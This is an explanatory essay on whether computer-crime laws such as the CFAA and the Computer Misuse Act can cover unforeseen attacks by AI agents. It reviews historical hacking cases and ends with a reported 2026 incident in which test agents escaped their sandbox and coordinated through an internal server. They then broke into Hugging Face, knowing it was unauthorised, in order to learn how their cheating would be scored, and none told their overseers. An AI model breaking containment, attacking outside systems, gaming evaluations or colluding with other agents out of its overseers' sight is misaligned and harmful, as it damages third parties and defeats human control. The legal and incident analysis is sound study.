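# Can laws written for human offenders cover unforeseen attacks by advanced AI?

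## What does it mean for a law to anticipate an attack that nobody has foreseen?

Hacking law is the part of criminal law that forbids people to enter computers without permission, damage them or take information from them. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law passed in 1986, and all fifty states have their own computer-crime statutes. Other laws let people sue for their losses and let regulators act against companies with poor security, and some newer statutes put duties on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The drafters of the older laws had in mind a human intruder who wanted to get in and knew he had no right to. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal by acting on computers with little or no step-by-step human direction, do not match that description. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the company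 Hugging Face without any human ordering it.

A law anticipates an unforeseen attack, in a modest sense, if it is already in force and its words apply to the attack. Legislatures routinely write laws whose words cover acts they have not thought of. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses gives a plain example in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*: killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, even though nobody who shaped the law of murder foresaw the device. On this view, most new technology does not create a need for the law to "catch up". How often existing wording covers an unforeseen attack depends a good deal on what is new about the attack.

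### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can be new in its method, usually because it exploits a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A security checklist of known weaknesses will not include such a flaw, but a law against unauthorised entry will generally still cover the attack, because the offence does not depend on how the intruder got in.

It is harder to say whether a law anticipates an attack that is new in its scale or speed. Breaking into a thousand companies in one night is the same offence as breaking into one, committed a thousand times, so the statute's wording still covers it. But reporting deadlines and other procedures around the statute were designed for crimes committed at a human pace and may no longer work, and investigators may not have time to find a suspect before the next break-in.

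The attacker can also be of a new kind, one that is not a person. The wording of criminal statutes can fail to cover such an attacker, since they address people and usually require proof of what a person had in mind.

In an invented case that has all three, a shipping company gives an AI agent the goal of getting its containers through ports sooner. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the booking software that many ports share, gets past the login page, reads the bookings and moves the company's containers to the front of the queue at forty ports in one night. Medicines spoil in the containers that lost their places. Nobody at the company told the agent to do this or knew about it. People have been accused of a similar scheme. In December 2022 federal authorities arrested two New Yorkers whom they accused of conspiring with Russian hackers to break into the taxi dispatch system at John F.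 Kennedy airport and charging drivers a fee to skip the queue. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) cites the case among its examples of computer crime.

### Crimes, torts and states of mind

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. One act can be both, and the CFAA provides for criminal penalties and private lawsuits.

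Most crimes have two parts, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) sets out the grades of mens rea in the Model Penal Code, a model statute to which American courts often refer. They are easiest to see in the port case:

- An engineer who wanted the break-in and set the agent to do it acted with purpose, or intent.
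- An engineer who did not want it, but was all but certain that the agent would do it, acted with knowledge.
- An engineer who had seen the agent probe login pages in tests, recognised a serious and unjustified risk and ran it anyway was reckless.
- An engineer to whom the danger never occurred, though it would have occurred to a reasonably careful one, was negligent.

The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for AI because it separates people who noticed a risk from people who did not. As the Congressional Research Service explains, negligence is generally not enough for criminal punishment, and where Congress has specified no mental state, courts generally require at least knowledge. A limited class of "public welfare" offences requires no guilty mind.

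Tort law generally requires less fault than criminal law, and liability usually rests on negligence. A person who owed others a duty of care must pay for the harm they caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, the law imposes strict liability, so the injured person need not prove fault.

### Four ways to cover what nobody imagined

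The most familiar technique is to write technology-neutral law, which describes the forbidden conduct or results without naming the technology. The word "hacking" appears nowhere in the CFAA, and its definition of "computer" covers almost any high-speed device that processes data, except automated typewriters, typesetters, hand-held calculators and similar devices. Courts have therefore been able to apply a text from the 1980s to smartphones and even to some microwave ovens, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, does the same. According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the treaty's parties, its neutral language lets the offences apply to "both current and future technologies".

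In the port case, this technique easily covers the unknown flaw. One of the CFAA's main offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information, and it applies however the intruder got past the login page. The involvement of forty ports makes the case bigger but doesn't change its nature. The difficulty is the word "intentionally", because no person at the shipping company intended such access.

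A weakness of general wording is that someone must still decide what it means. The CFAA never defines "authorisation", and courts were still arguing about it more than thirty-five years later. Scholars disagree about how well such drafting works. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of tort, contract and crime is as ready for AI as it was for earlier machines, and that hurried new statutes do more harm than good. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* is more pessimistic, arguing that four decades of technology-neutral default rules in copyright have led to many revisions and to unequal treatment of technologies that do much the same thing. In a 2007 article, Bennett Moses held that neutral drafting may treat existing technologies properly but is ineffective once technology changes, and that institutions matter more than wording. The disagreement is partly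 about who should decide how the law applies to new technology. Dickinson trusts judges to do this case by case, which seems most justified when a new attack differs from an old one only in its method.

A legislature can also forbid a result and leave the means open, as the law of murder does. The CFAA has an offence of this type, knowingly causing damage to certain computers by sending a program, code or command. Altering booking records at forty ports plausibly counts as damage, whatever flaw let the agent in. But the word "knowingly" again raises the problem that no human may have had the required state of mind. Such a law can cover methods its drafters never imagined, but only if they thought of the harm. For example, an intruder who reads a rival's secret plans and leaves every file unchanged may not have caused damage.

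The law can also impose a duty to take care, which lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a rule. "Passwords must have at least twelve characters" is a rule, because it fixes in advance exactly what a company must do. "Reasonable security" is a standard, because a court or regulator works out what it requires case by case. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, a phrase that does not mention computers. The commission began using these words in 2005 against companies whose weak security had let hackers reach consumers' data, as the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Under the statutory test, quoted in the law firm Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015), a practice is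 unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits do not outweigh.

Under a duty of care, the port case depends on what people did rather than on the agent's purposes. An injured cargo owner can ask whether the shipping company let the agent reach systems it had no need to reach, whether anyone was watching it that night, and whether the maker of the booking software had tested its login page. None of this requires showing that any human meant harm, which is why a duty of care is the most promising of the four routes when the attacker is not a person. The duty is limited by foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of the kind that occurred. The legislators who wrote the duty need not have foreseen the attack, but the company that owed it must have been able to, at least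 in outline, when it acted. The duty may therefore not cover an attack that would have surprised everyone.

Finally, a legislature can give an authority power to add detail later. Suppose a statute lets a transport regulator set binding security rules for ports. After the night of the forty ports, the regulator could require a human to approve any large change to the queue. That rule would bind the company in future but would not help the owners of the spoiled medicines. An authority also cannot go beyond the words of its statute. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), which the Congressional Research Service summarises, the Supreme Court reviewed the federal firearms agency's decision to class bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle mimic automatic fire, as machine guns. Congress had defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function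 of the trigger". The Court held that a rifle with a bump stock does not do that, so the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress would have to amend the statute to extend the ban. The Budapest Convention has a milder version of this technique. Since 2012 its committee has issued guidance notes on how existing articles apply to particular problems, such as networks of hijacked computers. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Guidance Notes* (2025) explains that these notes represent the parties' common understanding.

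### Why criminal law can stretch only so far

Under an old principle of criminal law, people must be able to know beforehand what the law forbids. This makes it harder for a judge to read an old offence even a little more widely to cover a harmful new act.

The classic American case is *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison under a 1919 statute on stolen motor vehicles, which covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that a thief is unlikely to read the statute first, but thought it reasonable for the law to give "fair warning" in language that ordinary people understand, and in ordinary speech a vehicle moves on land. He refused to extend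 the statute on the guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. As Holmes noted, aeroplanes were well known in 1919, so Congress had overlooked them rather than failed to foresee them. His reasoning still applies to acts that legislators could not have imagined, because the statute gives the defendant no more warning in those cases.

In Europe the same idea is called the legality principle. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars punishment for an act that was not a crime when the defendant committed it. It also means that only law can define a crime and that courts may not extend an offence by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024). American courts reach similar results through two doctrines. The void-for-vagueness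 doctrine requires a criminal law to have "sufficient definiteness" for ordinary people to understand it, both to give them notice and to prevent arbitrary enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*. When a criminal statute remains ambiguous between two plausible readings, the rule of lenity requires the court to choose the one that favours the defendant. *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* traces the rule to the aims of giving fair warning and keeping the definition of crimes with the legislature.

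How much protection lenity gives is uncertain. Courts once applied it wherever a reasonable doubt about the statute's reach remained, but in one line of a 1974 case the Supreme Court referred to "grievous ambiguity", a much higher bar. SCOTUSblog describes the rule today as "in disarray". New York and California abolished it more than a century ago, according to *Law, Language, and Lenity*.

The legality principle allows criminal law to develop. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that statutes must be somewhat vague to keep pace with changing circumstances, and that judges may clarify an offence gradually, provided that the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. A lack of earlier cases does not rule out a conviction. The court upheld the conviction of the first man German courts found guilty of genocide under their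 criminal code, and it accepted British judgments that convicted husbands of raping or trying to rape their wives. It also expects more foresight from people acting in a professional capacity, who can take legal advice. For example, it held that a French supermarket manager should have realised that selling certain products might count as the unlawful sale of medicines. A large AI developer with a legal department would have trouble arguing that its own liability was harder to foresee than his.

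In the port case, this suggests that a human who got past the login page through an unknown flaw could hardly complain of a lack of warning, because getting past a login page without permission is the essence of hacking. A company whose staff intended nothing would have a stronger complaint if a court read "intentionally" to cover it. According to the court's guide, punishment normally requires a "mental link" between the offender and the offence, although some forms of liability may rest on presumptions.

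### Why civil and regulatory law have more room

Part of the reason is that a criminal conviction brings public condemnation and perhaps prison, while a tort judgment mostly shifts a loss that has already happened from one party to another. If the shipping company does not pay for the spoiled medicines, their owners bear the loss. Courts have also always decided after the fact what reasonable care required, and people don't regard that as retroactive punishment.

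American courts also demand less notice outside criminal law. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. When the Federal Trade Commission sued, Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, in a passage reproduced by the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy. The court called the test "especially lax" for civil statutes that regulate economic activity, which fail it only when they are so vague as to be "no rule or standard at all". A prosecutor would have a much harder time relying on a standard as open as "unfair".

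This leeway is limited, at least in Europe. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, the European Court of Human Rights considers the legislature's name for it, its severity and, above all, the nature of the offence. A state that heavily punished AI companies for attacks nobody had foreseen would therefore still owe them fair warning, even if it called the punishment an administrative fine.

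## How did earlier hacking laws cope with attacks their drafters had not imagined?

When people first began breaking into computers, prosecutors often had to charge them under statutes written for something else. Courts had to decide how broadly to read those statutes, and legislatures how much to rewrite them. The cases below, from Britain, the Philippines and the United States, give some evidence about which kinds of wording can cover new kinds of attack.

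### Hacking as forgery

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, British Telecommunications' telephone-based information service. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill. Britain had no hacking offence, so prosecutors used the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. It punished anyone who made a "false instrument" to get somebody to accept it as genuine and so act to their own or another person's disadvantage.

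This statute was recent, and its drafters had thought about machines. They had extended "instrument" beyond paper to discs, tapes and other devices holding information "recorded or stored by mechanical, electronic or other means", and had provided that a machine could be the victim of the deception. But the prosecution still had to identify a false instrument. When a customer typed in a number and password, the Prestel computer held them briefly in a small area of memory, checked them against its records and erased them. The prosecution argued that this area of memory was the false instrument while it held the borrowed details, and that the hackers had made it by typing.

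A jury convicted both men in April 1986, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987. In *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld that decision. Lord Brandon held that "recorded" and "stored" ordinarily mean keeping something for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later. The Court of Appeal had also noted that the prosecution's forged instrument seemed to be the same piece of memory as the machine it had supposedly deceived. Its judges called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an unsuitable Act, and said it was for Parliament to decide whether gaining access by a trick should be a crime.

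According to the UK Parliament's record for 20 November 1987, the MP Alex Carlile asked whether the government would amend the forgery statute to cover hacking. Parliament instead passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorised access an offence in itself. The Act came into force on 29 August 1990, almost six years after the first Prestel break-ins.

Britain may not have needed a new statute so soon. MacEwan (2008) notes in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990* that shortly after the Act took effect, the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction under the Criminal Damage Act 1971. Gold and Schifreen had altered data, so prosecutors might have done better with criminal damage than with forgery. MacEwan thinks the government should have waited and let judges develop the law, a view close to Dickinson's general preference for old law over new statutes. But criminal damage would have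 been little use against an intruder who looked around without changing anything.

### The Love Bug

On 4 May 2000 a program called ILOVEYOU began copying itself between computers by email. It overloaded email systems in many countries and caused damage estimated at up to $10 billion, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. The suspect, a former computing student in the Philippines named Onel de Guzman, acknowledged that he might have released the program by accident but would not say whether he had written it.

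At the time of the Love Bug case, the Philippines had no statute on hacking. After a long search, investigators settled on a 1998 law against fraudulently obtaining money or goods with "access devices", which included credit cards and passwords. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules* that a senior justice official had ruled that the law did not apply to computer crimes. In *Lack of law for Love Bug case*, the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from reports of his memorandum, in which he observed that the 1998 law did not deal with hacking or its effects. In August prosecutors dropped all the charges, saying that the charges either did not apply to hacking or lacked sufficient evidence.

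By then the country had a hacking law. *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000), known as the Electronic Commerce Act, dates from 14 June 2000, six weeks after the outbreak. Its penalties section, reproduced in PNL Law's *Electronic Commerce Act of 2000*, covers unauthorised access to computer systems and interference with them, and mentions viruses by name. But prosecutors could not apply it to something done in May, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Love Bug charges dropped*. A broader law, the *Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012*, followed.

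ILOVEYOU is weak evidence that the law had failed to foresee a kind of attack, though it is often cited as an example, because computer viruses were familiar by 2000. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reported for Voice of America that the electronic commerce bill had been introduced in the Philippine Congress four years earlier. Legislators had the bill but had not passed it. Because criminal law cannot apply retroactively, a delay of six weeks had the same effect as having no law.

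### Flooding a mail server

Section 3 of Britain's 1990 Act made it an offence to cause an "unauthorised modification of the contents of any computer", if the offender intended to impair a computer, program or data and knew the modification was unauthorised. This offence fitted viruses, which alter what is on a machine. It was less clear whether it covered denial-of-service attacks, which send a computer so much traffic that legitimate users cannot get through. The attacker need not break in, and each message may be of a kind the computer is meant to receive.

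In December 2003 the insurer Domestic & General dismissed David Lennon, who was sixteen. On 30 January 2004 he set a program called Avalanche to email the company until somebody stopped it. He sent at least half a million emails, most of which named the company's human resources manager as the sender. In November 2005 a district judge ruled that Lennon had no case to answer. The judge held that section 3 dealt with malicious material such as viruses, and that a company that sets up a server to receive email has authorised people to send it.

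The High Court disagreed in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving email. He compared the owner to a householder, who consents to visitors walking up the path but not to having the letter box choked with rubbish. He suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had requested permission to start the program. Lennon's lawyer objected that nobody could tell which email made the sending a crime, so the offence was too uncertain to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge replied that the sending was unauthorised from the start because Lennon had always meant to disrupt the system. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

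Backbench members of Parliament had been trying to amend the Computer Misuse Act since 2002, according to Pinsent Masons, and the district judge's ruling strengthened their case. The *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which amended it, received royal assent on 8 November 2006, six months after the High Court's judgment (Bristows, 2006). It replaced "modification" with any unauthorised act in relation to a computer by a person who intends to impair its operation or is reckless about doing so. According to the official notes, the aim was to criminalise "all forms of denial of service attacks". A companion section, which made simple hacking a more serious offence, took effect in England and Wales only in October 2008, according to the Act's annotated text.

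Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Computer misuse offences*, note that courts had already read the 1990 Act as capable of covering denial of service, although there was wide support for a more specific offence. The amendment did not settle the question of authority, which the district judge had got wrong. Lennon's side accepted that his emails had modified the server's contents by adding data, and disputed only whether he had authority. The new offence also requires a lack of authority, so for a case like his, the High Court's reading of consent mattered more than the new wording. The new wording matters more for floods of traffic that leave no data on the target.

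The British law also went well beyond the attack that had prompted it. Parliament added recklessness at the committee stage in July 2006, although the Budapest Convention required states to criminalise only intentional interference. The treaty also refers to "serious" hindering, but the British text omits the word "serious". MacEwan warned that such breadth could prove a costly case of "legislative overkill".

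### The worm that spread too far

The American statute's first famous test came two years after it passed. As written in 1986, one provision of the CFAA punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of $1,000 or more within a year. "Federal interest" computers included those of the government and financial institutions, and computers in different states when an offender used more than one.

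Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He wrote a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, and released it on 2 November 1988 from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. It got into computers by exploiting errors in two common programs, using trusted connections between machines, and guessing passwords.

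Morris did not want the computers to crash, because that would have exposed the worm, so he programmed it to skip any machine that reported already having a copy. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time. He badly underestimated how often each machine would be checked, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

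On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" applies only to "accesses". Someone who deliberately enters a computer without authorisation is therefore guilty under this provision if damage follows, even if he did not intend it.

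The court relied mainly on the statute's history. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only before the access. A Senate report explained that the stricter word would protect people who accessed someone else's files by accident, which supported applying it to the access alone. In Morris's favour, the same report described the offence as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony, but the judges treated these as isolated remarks. A court more inclined to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour might have decided otherwise.

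Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts on the network. The court answered that he had used holes in the mail and directory programs to enter computers where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look people up. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The statute's general words thus covered a kind of attack that nobody had yet carried out on this scale, and they covered consequences that the attacker himself had not foreseen. Congress nevertheless rewrote the provision twice in the next five years. In 1994 it extended the offence to insiders, who had escaped the 1986 text when they sabotaged systems they were allowed to use. In doing so it made liability depend on the offender's attitude to the damage and dropped the question of whether he had broken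 in. An intruder who caused damage through mere carelessness no longer committed this offence. Congress repaired the mistake in 1996 by combining the two tests:

| Damage to a computer | 1986 | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, intentional | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| Intruder, reckless | Felony | Misdemeanour | Felony |
| Intruder, negligent | Felony | No crime | Misdemeanour |
| Authorised user, intentional | No crime | Felony | Felony |
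| Authorised user, reckless | No crime | Misdemeanour | No crime |
| Authorised user, negligent | No crime | No crime | No crime |

The 1996 scheme keeps the principle of *Morris* that intruders are liable for the damage they cause, even unintended damage, but it grades the offence as a felony (a serious crime) or a misdemeanour (a lesser one) according to the intruder's degree of fault.

The 1996 amendments also improved the definition of damage. The earlier list, "alters, damages, or destroys", left it unclear whether encrypting someone's files counted, since the original information survives in scrambled form. Congress replaced the list with any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Congress adopted this wording long before ransomware became a common crime, but it fits ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

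### When the words reached too far

The CFAA began as a narrow law. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress had in mind the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by dialling into a military computer. The first version, passed in 1984, protected national security information, certain financial information and government computers. The 1986 Act added new offences, but its rule against obtaining information still covered mainly financial and credit records.

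In 1996 Congress extended that rule to information from any "protected computer", a term that included every computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. As people connected more devices to the internet, courts came to read the term as covering practically all of them. The rule also affected people who were not intruders, because it applied to anyone who accessed a computer "without authorization" or "exceed[ed] authorized access". By the 2000s most people used computers every day under employers' policies and websites' terms of service, which they often broke. If breaking such terms exceeded authorised access, many ordinary people were committing federal crimes. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether it did.

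The Supreme Court considered this question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had permission to look up licence plates in a government database for law enforcement purposes. He ran a search in return for several thousand dollars, to find out whether someone was an undercover officer. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Both sides agreed that he was allowed to use the database, so the Court had to decide whether his improper purpose meant that he was not "entitled" to the information.

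Six justices held that it did not. On their reading, liability depends on whether a person may enter a computer and, once inside, whether they may open a particular file or folder. Van Buren could open the records, so his motive was irrelevant under this statute. The majority pointed out that the 1984 text referred to the purposes of a user's access and that Congress deleted the reference in 1986. It also noted that the statute's definitions of damage and loss concern the kind of technical harm hackers cause, which is a poor fit for the misuse of information by people entitled to see it.

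The justices in the majority thought the text settled the matter, but added that the government's interpretation would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Under that interpretation, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and someone who embellished an online dating profile might be too. The government replied that it had prosecuted only serious conduct. This did not reassure the majority, because the Justice Department's own policy stated only that prosecution for breaking terms of service "may not be warranted".

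Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three dissenters, started from property law. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and an employee entitled to pull the alarm in a fire may not pull it to delay a meeting. Thomas argued that entitlement depends on circumstances, and that Van Buren's gave him none. This is persuasive as a reading of ordinary English. The majority answered that, under the dissent's approach, a wrong purpose would make even a person's entry unauthorised, which would leave the second half of the rule almost redundant.

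English judges had faced almost the same facts in the 1990s. Two police officers, Mr and Mrs Bignell, had obtained records from the Police National Computer for private reasons. The Divisional Court distinguished "breaking into computers" from the "misuse of data" and held that the Bignells had not committed the offence. MacEwan criticises the decision and quotes the criminal lawyer J.C. Smith, who argued that a guest invited into a study to read the books has no permission to enter it to drink the sherry. The two countries had different statutes, but both based their offences on authority, and courts in both struggled to decide whether authority depends on purpose.

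*Van Buren* narrowed the CFAA without fully defining it. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too. Lower courts have since divided, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that a public website has no gate, even for a company that its owner has told to stay away. In a civil case, a federal court in Utah thought a reasonable jury could find that someone acted without authorisation by guessing the addresses of sensitive pages that had no password. Courts give the statute the same meaning in civil and criminal cases.

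### The wording of the treaties

The Budapest Convention of 2001 describes attacks largely by their effects. Article 5, as the notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* summarise it, requires states to criminalise the intentional serious hindering of a computer system by inputting, transmitting, damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. A flood of emails like Lennon's fits this easily, because the offence does not depend on whether the attacker modified anything. Article 6, on hacking tools, covers passwords "or similar data" that give access to a computer, so it can apply to kinds of login that did not exist in 2001. The treaty's committee has issued a guidance note on denial-of-service attacks, but a national court still has to apply its own country's statute.

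In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty on similar lines, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. More than sixty states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the convention takes effect only ninety days after the fortieth ratification. It uses the term "information and communications technology system" where the Budapest Convention uses "computer system", but it keeps the same basic offences, including intentional access without right.

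### Why some wording lasted

Laws seem to have lasted when their drafters had correctly identified the wrong to prohibit, even if they knew little about how people would commit it. Technology-neutral language was not enough by itself. The forgery statute in the Prestel case covered information stored by "electronic or other means" but still failed, because what Gold and Schifreen did was not really forgery. The Philippine access devices law was about fraudulently obtaining money, goods or services, which did not describe releasing a worm well. The CFAA provision in *Morris* prohibited the two things that were wrong with his conduct, entering without permission and causing damage.

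The history of the CFAA suggests a second condition: someone must keep updating the law and fixing its gaps. Congress amended it at least ten times between 1988 and 2020, and one of those amendments opened a new gap. General wording can also cause problems when ordinary life changes, even if attacks do not. In 1986 the drafters could easily have imagined Van Buren's misuse of a police database, but they could hardly have imagined that nearly everyone would spend the day using computers on terms set by somebody else.

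These are only a few cases, and they concern what the law covered more than how often it was enforced. Between 1990 and 2006, prosecutors in England and Wales brought proceedings against just 214 defendants whose main alleged offence was under the Computer Misuse Act, according to Home Office figures that MacEwan reports.

The attackers were also all people, so a court could look for the required state of mind in the person who had acted. Gold and Schifreen typed in the passwords, Lennon started the email program, and Van Buren ran the search. De Guzman's suggestion that he had released ILOVEYOU by accident might have tested this, but no court heard it. Morris came closest to losing control of his attack, since his worm selected targets automatically and multiplied far more than he had planned. But he had meant it to enter other people's computers, and his conviction rested on that intention.

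## What happened when AI models broke into real organisations in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that models under test had entered the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Unlike Morris, staff at these companies did not mean to enter outsiders' machines, but they had told the models to break into something, because the tests measured hacking ability. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, so it matters which parts outsiders have examined.

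### The test that led to Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which AI agents must exploit software flaws. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was told to use only a specified flaw in its target program and warned that any other approach would fail.

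Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and agents stuck on these tasks did most of the searching for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. It made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off its classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity in its public products. OpenAI (2026) explained in updates to its first disclosure that the agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal server.

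OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test it built afterwards, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An injured company could cite both findings to argue that OpenAI had effective precautions available.

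### What OpenAI's staff had noticed

The trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on the internal software server. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but others found the note and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online.

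On 27 June a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and the next day staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July.

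OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. If so, the handover was probably poor, since the June responders had already identified the board. The company's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly in how much it concedes. In the technical report, it says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter public version it says they "should have".

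A court would ask whether these warnings made the later break-in foreseeable. They showed that the agents could escape and would keep trying, but not necessarily that the agents would attack another company. An episode on 26 May comes closer to showing that. Agents in a different training run used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion, and it is unclear whether any staff knew of the May episode at the time.

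### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining credentials that its users had exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, includes about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 July at 02:28 UTC and 13 July at 14:14. For part of these four and a half days, the agents used a computer rented by a customer of another company as a base. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems for "roughly two and a half days", according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

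The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a related test. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and altered a private code repository, although the change never reached a product. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials. The alteration and the cost of the clean-up may matter under hacking laws that require damage or loss.

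Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about activity on OpenAI's internal network led the company to investigate. It connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

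### What the agents' reasoning recorded

These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. One agent wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the scope of the task. Another noted that its instructions were to exploit the test target and that it should not harm real infrastructure. It paused until a second agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, including one that described the activity as "clearly unethical". But none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

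About 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they realised it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat. The review found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many already had an answer and feared that a scorer would notice how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained. Hugging Face and OpenAI had initially believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

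In July a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the later evidence fairly well. Fortune's own conclusion that the AI didn't know it was hacking does not fit that evidence. The agents' published reasoning shows them recognising that they were attacking a real company, whatever it means for a machine to "know" something.

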